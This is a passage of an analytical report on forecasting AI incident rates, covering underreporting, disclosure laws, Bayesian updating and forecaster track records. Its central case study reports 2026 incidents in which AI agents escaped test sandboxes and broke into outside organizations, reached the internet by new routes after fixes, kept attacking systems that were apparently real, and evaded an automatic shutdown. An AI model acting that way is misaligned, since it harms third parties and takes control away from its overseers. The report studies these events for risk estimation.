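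Eastern Eye reports that the Observatory has recorded more than 1,600 cases in 2026 and relies on people describing them on X. Most come from software developers who use AI at work. The Observatory believes it is missing many cases, because somebody has to notice each one, recognize that it matters and post about it.

Growth in use explains little of the July jump, since use grows by only about 13% a month at the average pace in Trout and colleagues' index. Either AI systems began to misbehave more often, or developers began to post about it more. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion that month, which may well have made people more alert to such behavior and more eager to share examples. One way to tell would be to count the same developers' posts about ordinary AI bugs. If those also doubled, most of the jump probably came from developers posting more.

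The posts are better evidence that such behavior happens than of how often it happens. Tommy Shaffer-Shane of the Centre for Long Term Resilience said some people believe AI systems misbehave like this only in tests, and 1,600 cases from everyday work count against that belief, whatever share of incidents gets reported.

The OECD monitor also listed an article about July's total as a separate entry, because the article described harms that had occurred. A rise in one collection can therefore add to the count in another, and a forecaster who treats the two as independent confirmation is partly counting the same posts twice.

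### What companies disclose

Companies often know about incidents that never make the news, so their own disclosures could supply the missing cases. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tested whether filings with the US securities regulator do this. They matched 307 entries in the AI Incident Database to 21 companies listed in the United States and searched the filings each company made over the following 12 months. The filings specifically mentioned only four of the incidents (1.3%) and mentioned a legal consequence of three more.

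The seven incidents that the filings covered mostly involved large financial effects or formal legal proceedings. Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise. Severity made no detectable difference to whether the filings covered an incident, although seven cases are too few to detect one. The filings covered two of the 42 most severe incidents.

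The 1.3% is the chance that an incident already in the database also appears in a filing. A forecaster instead needs the reporting probability in the identity, which is the chance that an incident reaches the database. The low figure doesn't mean that companies broke the law, since they only have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important.

Allmendinger and colleagues found much the same in a larger sample of 1,901 incidents. The companies involved reported fewer than 2% of them. Their filings warned of the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information people rely on. Filings are therefore a poor way to find missing incidents, especially harms that cost the company nothing.

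### When reporting becomes compulsory

New laws will raise the reporting probability for some incidents. Mengesha and colleagues describe the duties as they stood in May 2026:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024), Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities |
| EU AI Act (2024), Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, to the EU AI Office |
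| California's SB 53 (2025) | A handful of frontier AI developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025), from 2027 | A handful of frontier AI developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control |

They found no AI-specific reporting duty anywhere else. The European definition of a serious incident also excludes many harms that most people would call serious. None of these laws requires authorities to publish the reports, so public databases may change little while regulators build a much fuller record. Regulators and outside forecasters could then have very different base rates for the same kind of incident.

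Suppose 400 incidents of some kind happen every year and news-based databases record 40 of them. Reporting then becomes mandatory, and 240 a year are reported. Joining the two series would show a sixfold increase in recorded incidents, even though the true rate is still 400 a year.

A forecaster can allow for this in a Poisson regression by adding a term for the duty:

log(expected count) = log(exposure) + α + β × year + γ × D,

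where D is 0 before the duty starts and 1 afterwards. The count is then free to jump by a factor of e^γ on that date without affecting the trend β. But the regression would also attribute a real jump in danger at that moment to the duty, and it needs several years of data from after the start.

Other evidence can help distinguish more reporting from more incidents. If someone keeps the news-based series going under its old rules and it stays flat, the new reports probably don't reflect a new danger. Systems outside the law can serve as a comparison. If reports rise sixfold for covered systems and 1.5-fold for the rest, the reporting duty explains roughly a factor of four. Deaths are harder to overlook than minor errors, so a surge in minor reports without more deaths also suggests that reporting has increased.

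The new reports can also improve estimates of past incidents. Suppose 24 of the 240 compulsory reports also appear in the news-based database. The database then includes about 10% of incidents, so the 40 a year it recorded in the past probably meant about 400. Companies may be more likely to report incidents that journalists already know about, which would put the true share below 10% and the true number above 400. Forecasters would need access to the reports to do this calculation, or at least a regulator willing to check the overlap.

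A reporting duty can also change how often incidents happen. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also note that companies' warnings about cyber risk became less strongly associated with later breaches after 2011, when new guidance led companies to publish such warnings regardless of their exposure. If AI companies similarly start to report every trivial malfunction as a precaution, the count will rise and regulators will learn less from each report.

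### Measuring all three factors

An audit could settle much of the dispute, because it wouldn't depend on anyone choosing to report. Every quarter, a developer would have reviewers check a random sample of agent runs for incidents under a fixed definition, then count how many of those incidents had reached any database. The developer already knows how many runs there were, so it would know the exposure, the incident rate per run and the probability that an incident is reported. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts after its agents' break-ins, which suggests that such an audit is feasible.

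If one run in 10,000 contains an incident, half a million runs would contain about 50. If five of those had reached a database, the estimated reporting probability would be about 10%, with a 95% range from 3% to 22%. That estimate is imprecise, but it would be enough to detect a drop from 50% to 10%. A drop that large could explain the whole decline in Trout and colleagues' ratio.

An audit this size would probably find no severe incidents, so it would do little to improve the estimates that matter most to a catastrophe insurer. Reviewers also can't see what happens after a conversation ends. To count suicides or frauds in which AI played a part, researchers would need death investigations, fraud complaints and insurance claims that routinely record whether the person had used an AI system, and which one.

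## How far new incidents should move an estimate: the 2026 agent break-ins

Two forecasters who agree on how likely an incident is can differ by a factor of two after learning of the same new case, because they disagree about how much evidence their old estimate was worth. Suppose both expect 0.1 incidents of some kind per year. One uses a gamma prior with a shape of 0.5 and a rate parameter of 5, which carries the same weight as observing half an incident in five years. The other uses a shape of 5 and a rate parameter of 50, equivalent to five incidents in fifty years.

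| Prior | Expected per year at first | After a year with one incident | After a year with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 5) | 0.1 | 1.5/6 = 0.25 | 0.5/6 = 0.08 |
| (5, 50) | 0.1 | 6/51 = 0.12 | 5/51 = 0.10 |

Initially, the two priors give an 8.7% and a 9.4% chance of at least one incident in the next year. Readers can't tell from those forecasts which forecaster would react more strongly to a new incident, so anyone publishing an estimate should also report the strength of its prior. The stronger prior would need eight incidents in one year to reach a rate of 0.25 incidents a year.

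The rate parameter is easier to choose if you think of it as the number of incident-free years that would halve the estimate. Someone who would halve their estimate after five such years should use 5. A value of 50 may be reasonable for a rate based on decades of data from similar machines, but it is hard to defend for AI agents, which change within months.

### Testing for a jump in the rate

Another weakness of a strong prior is that it assumes the rate has always been the same. After three incidents in half a year, the (5, 50) prior gives 8/50.5, or 0.16 per year, even though most people would suspect that something had changed.

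A forecaster can include that suspicion from the start. Suppose they give a 5% chance that the rate has risen from 0.1 to 1 per year, and a 95% chance that it is still 0.1. The *Bayes factor* is the probability of the new data if the rate has risen, divided by their probability if it hasn't. For k independent incidents in half a year, it is

(0.5^k × e^(−0.5)) ÷ (0.05^k × e^(−0.05)) = 10^k × e^(−0.45), or about 0.64 × 10^k.

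Multiplying the old odds by the Bayes factor gives the new odds. The old odds are 5 to 95, or 0.053. One incident has a Bayes factor of 6.4, so the new odds are 0.34, which is a probability of 25%.

| Independent incidents in half a year | Bayes factor | Chance that the rate has risen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 3% |
| 1 | 6.4 | 25% |
| 2 | 64 | 77% |
| 3 | 638 | 97% |

The 5% is a judgment, and it matters less as incidents accumulate. Starting from 1% instead, one incident gives 6% and three give 87%.

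Whether the incidents are independent matters much more. If all three certainly had the same cause, they count as one event, and the chance of a rise is 25% instead of 97%. A forecaster who isn't sure about the cause should still stay close to the lower number. If one cause in ten produces three incidents and the other nine produce one each, the chance of a rise is only 30%. At the old rate, the chance of three separate causes within half a year is about one in 50,000, so a shared cause is a much more likely explanation, even though shared causes are uncommon. If only one cause in a hundred produced three incidents, the chance of a rise would be 62%.

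### What happened, and when people learned of it

The agent break-ins of 2026 raise all of these problems. A break-in here means a model getting into another organization's computer systems without permission while its developer is training or testing it.

Between July 9 and 13, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skill escaped an environment meant to be isolated and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an AI agent on July 16. Outsiders could have blamed criminals until July 21, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had already seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was.

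OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search began on July 23 and found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had left a connection open by mistake. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything. On September 9, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. The first search had missed it because the list of runs with possible internet access was incomplete. Staff found the missing runs in August while preparing material for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

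The security firm Irregular had built the tests in all four of Anthropic's cases, and other developers used Irregular too. Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, reports that OpenAI disclosed a separate case on August 4, in which a model attacked a real website with the same name as its fictional target. Meta confirmed a case the next day. Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, reports that Irregular called Meta's case "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed.

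Google's models broke into three companies in May. The public learned of it on September 18, when Google confirmed a Wall Street Journal report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular had told the affected developers in late July. Google said it hadn't needed to announce the break-ins because its safety checks had worked as intended.

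On September 26, Axios reported that tens of thousands of episodes were under investigation. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* adds that these included failed attempts. Earlier that week, Australia's prime minister revealed that OpenAI agents had broken into a government portal for health statistics. OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency.

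| Break-in | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | September 9 |
| Anthropic, first three cases | April to July | July 30 |
| Google, three companies | May | September 18 |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 9 to 13 | July 16 and 21 |

These cases happened over seven months, but none became public until mid-July, and then they were disclosed in quick succession. The earliest was among the last to be disclosed. Database dates can also mislead. The OECD entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated September 1 but describes events from April to July.

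### A forecaster on July 1, 2026

Suppose a forecaster on July 1 wants to estimate the chance of a break-in during the next six months. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases by June in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, but the forecaster knows of no break-in in three years of agent testing. With one virtual event, the counting rule gives a chance of 1 − 3/3.5, or 14%.

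The three years are generous. Anthropic, for example, began its cybersecurity tests only in February 2025. Counting from that date would give 26%.

Missing information made a bigger difference. The formula was no worse on July 1 than it would be in September, but at least three incidents were missing from the record. If the forecaster had known of the January and May cases and counted each as one incident, the estimate would have been 1 − (3/3.5)³, or 37%. Adding one of Anthropic's April incidents would have raised it to 46%.

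The table shows how the estimate should change if the forecaster keeps the same formula and treats the rate as constant. Each percentage is the chance of at least one further incident in the six months after that date. One column counts every organization that a model broke into. The other counts causes, treating the escape that led to the Hugging Face break-in as one and the connections left open in Irregular's tests as another. The forecaster assumes that the Australian case has the same cause as the Hugging Face break-in.

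| Date | News | Organizations so far | Estimate counting organizations | Estimate counting causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1 | None | 0 | 14% | 14% |
| July 21 | OpenAI and Hugging Face | 1 | 26% | 26% |
| July 30 | Anthropic, three organizations | 4 | 53% | 36% |
| August 5 | OpenAI's second case and Meta's | 6 | 65% | 36% |
| September 9 | Anthropic's January case | 7 | 69% | 35% |
| September 18 | Google, three companies | 10 | 80% | 35% |
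| September 26 | Australian portal | 11 | 82% | 35% |

The size of the update also depends on how much weight the forecaster gives the prior. On July 21 the expected rate rises from 0.33 to 0.65 per year. It would have risen only to 0.40 if the forecaster had given the same starting rate the weight of five incidents in fifteen years.

After Anthropic's July 30 disclosure, the blogger Willison (2026) wrote that this was "turning into something of a pattern". In both columns, the estimate should rise that day. The columns differ on the later news, most of which concerned further effects of the same mistake. The forecaster could learn this quickly, since Anthropic named Irregular on July 30 and eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026) had relayed CNBC's report of the connection by August 11.

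The 35% depends on how the forecaster groups the cases. The table leaves out a case from the UK AI Security Institute, which recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The testers in that case had deliberately given Anthropic's model internet access, so Irregular's mistake can't explain what happened. Counting the case as a third cause would raise the estimate to 44%. If the Australian case also had its own cause, the estimate would be 51%.

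The earlier test starts with a 5% chance that the rate of new causes rose from 0.1 to 1 per year. Two causes between January and July 2026 give a Bayes factor of about 59 for a rise on January 1, which raises the chance to 76%. But a forecaster who picks January 1 because the first known case happened that month is fitting the date to the data. Spreading the 5% evenly over the start of each half-year since July 2023 gives a 57% chance of a rise. A rise is more likely than not, but two causes don't establish it. Treating the eleven organizations as independent would make a rise look certain.

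### One mistake, seven models

Irregular's mistake is a single observation of how often people leave a test environment open. But seven models from four companies went through the opening, which is much better evidence about what models do when a hacking task can lead them to a real target. To turn that evidence into a rate, a forecaster would also need to know how many runs had an open connection and ended without a break-in.

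How far to raise the estimate for other settings depends on which of these was the real problem. Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in human-built environments. Anthropic initially described its cases in a similar way, as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. If that view is right, careful configuration should remove most of the risk.

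Six weeks later, Anthropic concluded that its models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Researchers restarted the most serious run, which involved Claude Mythos 5, from intermediate points and changed the evidence the model saw. The model still attacked when they made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped on its own during its original run, but it carried on in most of the reruns, so its restraint may have been luck.

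The later account is more convincing because it is based on experiments, while the first relied heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It also supports raising the estimate more wherever a capable agent might find an opening. But Anthropic thinks the behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to attack anything. An insurer covering appointment-booking agents should therefore raise its estimate much less than one covering security tests.

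### Hundreds of agents and one event

The Hugging Face break-in could count as one incident or as thousands. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* counts it as one. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* reports about 17,600 recovered actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. Hundreds of agents took part and also got into four accounts on other services.

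To estimate frequency, the forecaster should ask whether one part of an incident would have happened without the others. OpenAI's agents passed on what they had discovered and others built on it, so their actions weren't independent and should count as one event. The four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company should also count as one event, because all four stemmed from a real company sharing its name with a fictional one.

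The number of organizations still matters for the size of the loss. In the table, two causes led to break-ins at eleven organizations, an average of 5.5 each. A forecaster who counts causes expects 0.46 new ones in the next six months, and therefore break-ins at about 2.5 organizations, compared with about 1.9 when counting organizations directly. Counting causes therefore doesn't lower the expected total loss. It gives a 65% chance of no break-ins and a smaller chance of many at once, which should worry an insurer with many customers more than a few break-ins spread evenly over time. The average of 5.5 is very rough because it comes from only two causes, one of which accounts for nine of the eleven organizations.

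### Evidence from a search

Anthropic looked for break-ins because OpenAI had disclosed one, but that doesn't make its findings less independent as evidence, since the search would have found nothing if Anthropic's models had never broken into anything. Irregular's mistake does make them dependent.

Dating incidents by when people found them makes a burst of searching look like a burst of break-ins. The search also shows that the three quiet years were only partly observed. A search that covers a known number of runs, such as Anthropic's later search of 481 million transcripts, avoids both problems because it gives the number of incidents and the number of runs searched for the same period.

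Forecasters rarely hear about searches that find nothing. The news might look the same whether four developers searched and all found break-ins, which would make the problem nearly universal, or ten searched and six found nothing, which would make it much less common. A developer's silence doesn't show that it found nothing, since Google knew of its case for weeks before saying anything. A forecaster should ask each developer whether it has searched, what the search covered and what it found.

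### Widening the definition

As the story grew, so did the range of behavior that people counted.

| What counts | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Organizations that models broke into | 11 |
| The same, plus websites that agents used without permission | More than 20 |
| Times OpenAI lost control of its agents, according to California | More than 80 |
| Episodes under investigation | Tens of thousands |

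The Indian Express (2026) reports that agents linked to OpenAI used at least ten outside websites as message boards, spamming the sites but not hacking them. According to CTech, OpenAI's review also found agents that had escaped their test environments but apparently never left the company's own network. The figure of 80 comes from a lawsuit that California filed on November 16. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that it doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

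A count of loss-of-control incidents is the wrong data for updating a prior for break-ins. Eighty incidents in a little over three years would give a rate of about 25 per year, seven times the rate based on eleven organizations, even though nothing more had happened.

A forecaster who prefers the wider definition, which counts agents that ignored what users wanted, must also apply it to the years before July's break-ins. METR's 44 cases over three years, plus one virtual event, give a rate of 15 per year. Adding the eleven break-ins raises this by about 15%, to 17. Under the narrow definition, which counts only break-ins, the same eleven raise the rate elevenfold, from 0.33 to 3.7 per year.

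### Fixes and paused training

An incident changes the behavior of the people who could cause the next one. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23. By the end of August it had resumed them with real-time monitoring and checks that the environment was sealed, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Irregular said in September that it had fixed all known problems. OpenAI delayed training after the Hugging Face break-in, and later suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an automatic shutdown failed on September 20.

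The pauses reduce exposure, and the fixes reduce the rate of incidents per test. Suppose that tests run for only four of the next six months, and that fixes and better models halve the risk of each test. The six months then carry as much risk as two months did before, and the estimate from counting causes falls from 35% to 14%, the same as the forecaster's starting estimate on July 1.

Halving is an assumption, but some evidence supports it. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models always first identified the environment as simulated, so the difference may be smaller in real systems.

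Some fixes should lower an estimate more than others. Closing a connection that someone left open by mistake removes that cause of incidents, but blocking an agent that keeps trying may only lead it to find another route. By July 8, OpenAI had rebuilt the software that its agents had misused, and agents found a new way onto the internet the same day. The failure on September 20 also came after OpenAI had tightened its security, although in that case the model reached an outside chatbot and didn't break into anything.

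An incident should also stay in the count after its cause is fixed. Irregular's mistake can't happen again in the same form, but it is still evidence of how often people make mistakes of that kind. Removing incidents once their causes are fixed would make the record look clean no matter how many had occurred.

### A procedure for revising the estimate

A forecaster can settle most of these questions before the next incident, when no answer yet favors anyone. The first step is to define the event. The definition should cover who has to be harmed, what counts as access, when several break-ins are one event, and whether the forecast is about what happens or what becomes public. For example, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus asks whether anyone will confirm by the end of 2026 that the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in stole the weights, or learned parameters, of an OpenAI model.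 Fourteen forecasters put the chance of confirmation at 7%, but they could reasonably give a higher chance that the theft happened at all.

Next, the forecaster writes down the prior, its strength, and the chance that the rate has already changed. On July 1, the record for break-ins might be a prior of one virtual event in three years and a 5% chance that the rate has already risen tenfold. Anyone can then check whether a later estimate differs because of the news or because the forecaster changed these assumptions.

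Forecasters should review an estimate after a new incident, a major model release or a large change in the amount of testing. They should also review it on fixed dates, such as the start of each quarter, because someone who reviews an estimate only after bad news will never lower it. Each quarter without a new incident should lower the estimate slightly, for example from 35% to 33% when counting causes.

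The log should record when each incident happened, when it became known, and what caused it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites aviation, where investigators classify causes at four levels, including the organization and its supervision as well as the people directly involved. Such a log would have quickly shown the link between Anthropic, Meta and Google, because each entry would have listed the same supplier.

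Forecasters should record late discoveries in a separate column. When the January case surfaced in September, the forecaster should have added it to January, recalculated the July 1 estimate, and kept the original 14% for scoring. Anthropic's January case took about eight months to become public and Google's took about four, so a forecaster should also treat the count for the latest half-year as incomplete.

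Delays and disclosure rates will also change. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 of more than 80 cases of lost control, or at most about a third. In September OpenAI admitted that it hadn't disclosed its agents' takeover of a German wiki and promised a framework for reporting such behavior, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). If the framework or the new reporting laws lead OpenAI to report a larger share of cases, its published count will rise even if its agents' behavior doesn't change.

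Finally, the forecaster scores the estimate on a date chosen in advance. Suppose they publish both the 82% and the 35% on September 26, for the six months to late March 2027. If testing continues at the usual pace, the chance of no break-ins is 18% when counting organizations and 65% when counting causes. A period without break-ins would therefore favor counting causes by a factor of 3.6. If companies test much less than usual, the forecaster needs to recalculate both forecasts using the actual amount of testing, because the absence of break-ins would then be weaker evidence for counting causes.

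The estimate based on the count of organizations gives only a 5% chance of about eleven months without a break-in, so a gap that long would show fairly clearly that the update was too large. It would take longer to show this for the count of causes, because the chance of no break-ins falls to 5% only after about five and a half years. Evidence that the count of causes led to too small an update could come sooner, since three or more new, unrelated causes within six months would have had only a 2% chance.

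If audits of older records found several break-ins from 2024 and 2025, the July 1 estimate would have been much too low, but there would be less reason to think the rate jumped in 2026. The forecaster should then raise the estimate of the long-run rate and lower the estimated chance of a jump.

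## How forecasts made from thin precedent have turned out

A single scored estimate is weak evidence about the method that produced it. Comparing counting rules, borrowed rates, trends and causal models requires many forecasts from each, along with known outcomes. Because rare events provide few outcomes, even long track records can fail to show which method works best.

### How many outcomes a comparison needs

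Suppose one forecaster gives every possible AI incident in a set of questions a 2% chance, and another gives each one 5%. A common way to compare them is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the incident happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 5% forecaster does worse by 0.05² − 0.02² = 0.0021 on each question where the incident doesn't happen, and better by 0.98² − 0.95² = 0.0579 on each question where it does. One incident therefore offsets about 28 questions without one.

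If one forecaster gives each of 20 questions a 2% chance and another gives each 5%, the 5% forecaster wins if at least one event happens and otherwise loses. The worse forecaster therefore wins about a third of the time if the true chance is 2%, and 36% of the time if it is 5%. The better forecaster needs about 400 independent questions to win roughly 95% of the time. With that many questions, the expected number of events is about 8 if the true chance is 2% and about 20 if it is 5%.

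Few projects resolve 400 questions, even across all subjects. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a public program that ran for seven seasons, scored 298 questions across all its subjects. Questions about AI incidents are also rarely independent. For example, Irregular's mistake would have settled separate questions about Anthropic, Google and Meta at once.

### The 2022 tournament

The best-known track record on these subjects comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Some of its 169 participants were experts in a relevant field, and others were *superforecasters*, who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes by mid-2025.

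The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
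| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The same rapid improvement in language models produced all four outcomes, so they are closer to one observation than to four. It is therefore more sensible to say that the results favor the experts by a factor of two to four than by a factor of about 65, which is the product of the four ratios.

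Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The difference between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. The experts tended to expect faster change, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. For example, the median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

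Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. These results give some support to counting rules and fitted trends, but less than they appear to, because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule will do very well on such questions until something changes.

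The correlations between short-term accuracy and views about risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so the organizers could not use accuracy to judge whose long-term estimates to trust, as they had hoped to do. With 38 questions, the test could easily have missed a modest relationship, but the scores currently provide no basis for choosing between 3% and 0.38%.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly moved either side, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. People who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Karger and colleagues think this fits people who look for confirming evidence when they are less likely to be embarrassed by a bad score. It also fits people who expect the danger to come late, so the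 pattern alone doesn't show that the worried forecasters were biased.

### What an error about capabilities implies

People who underestimated AI's mathematical ability did not necessarily underestimate its dangers, because skill alone doesn't cause an incident.

Suppose two forecasters in 2022 both gave a 5% chance that an AI agent would break into a company by the end of 2026. One thought there was a 10% chance that agents would have the skill by then, and a 50% chance of a break-in if they did. The other put these chances at 50% and 10%. Once agents have the skill, the first forecaster should raise their estimate to 50% and the second to 10%. The superforecasters' poor results on AI are therefore a good reason to ask how much a low estimate of risk depended on expecting slow progress. An estimate that depended mostly on slow progress should rise a lot, but a better AI score on a mathematics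 test is hardly a reason to raise one that depended on confidence in safeguards.

### Concerned experts and skeptics

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute studied why people disagree so much about AI risk. It recruited 11 domain experts who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and the effective altruism community suggested the worried experts, so that group doesn't represent AI experts in general. The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating and forecasting.

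The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' went from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap. Doubts about whether powerful AI will exist don't explain it either, since the skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%.

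Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty, so most of the disagreement would remain in 2030.

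The groups started from different base rates. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a rapid extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The institute describes these starting points but does not estimate how much of the gap between the groups' forecasts they explain.

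Different reference classes could explain the whole gap between the groups' forecasts. Moving from 0.12% to 20% multiplies the odds by about 210, and in Freitas-Groff's collection of reference classes, switching from other alleged threats of extinction to newly intelligent species multiplies them by about 1,400. But this doesn't show that reference classes caused the gap, because the groups also disagreed about whether society would respond well, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, and how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone.

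Timing also accounts for much of the disagreement. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and counted very low well-being and large falls in population as well as extinction, the concerned group's estimate was 40% and the skeptics' was 30%. The longer period and broader definition cut the ratio between the groups' estimates from about 170 to 1.3.

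The concerned group relied more on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics distrusted. One reader of the institute's summary suggested that this difference follows from the positions, because skeptics can point out that nothing like this has happened before, while anyone who predicts a break with precedent has to explain why it will occur. Another reader accepted this explanation but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. That reply describes the record fairly, but it is also an argument from a broad reference class.

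### What forecasters expected in 2025 and 2026

The same institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. The superforecasters, who were more skeptical than the experts about extinction, thought this smaller disaster slightly more likely than the experts did.

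Both experts and superforecasters thought that, if such an event happens by 2050, there is a one-in-four chance of it happening by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. For the experts, this implies an overall chance of roughly 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035, almost exactly what a constant rate of about 4% a year would produce. That rate is close to the 5% that the Jeffreys prior gave for an event with 50 deaths in 2027, after ten years without one. These are medians of separate answers, so few individuals may hold precisely this view. Still, the panel's forecasts are strikingly similar to those of a counting rule, given how quickly AI is changing.

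Estimates from other projects, which cover AI disasters of different sizes, vary widely. In January 2025, 135 Metaculus forecasters gave a median probability of 75% that an AI malfunction would cause 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032 (*Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous reasoning and can revise their answers over several rounds.

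| Source | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | 62% |
| LEAP experts | The same event | By 2031 | About 16% |
| Metaculus, autumn 2025 | AI malfunction with 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Before 2032 | 80% |
| Metaculus, autumn 2025 | AI malfunction with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage | Before 2032 | 40% |
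| Delphi study | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or similar harm to society, from dangerous AI capabilities | Late 2025 to late 2030 | 21.5% |
| LEAP experts | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | 0.08% with slow AI progress, 1% with rapid progress |

Different damage thresholds can explain why Metaculus's 80% is so much higher than LEAP's 16% for almost the same period. Knight Capital's $440 million loss was nearly half of the $1 billion that the Metaculus question requires, but less than half of one percent of LEAP's $100 billion. If the chance of exceeding a loss is inversely proportional to its size, losses above $1 billion are 100 times as common as losses above $100 billion. The gap between the forecasts is much smaller, since the 80% implies a yearly rate only six or seven times LEAP's.

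Metaculus also requires that a malfunction cause the event. According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, this excludes disasters that a human ordered an AI system to cause and those due to human negligence, such as failing to monitor the system. LEAP's forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure, followed by events involving military systems. Many of these events would not count as malfunctions.

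Wording can't explain the whole gap between the Metaculus and LEAP forecasts, because the two groups also disagree about the risk. An AI malfunction that kills 1,000 people or causes $200 billion in damage would almost certainly also meet LEAP's definition, so it should be less likely than the event LEAP asked about. Yet Metaculus forecasters put it at 25% in December 2024 and 40% in autumn 2025, compared with LEAP's 16%. Only about 40 people had answered the Metaculus question, and the rise within a year suggests that a few of them could move the median a long way.

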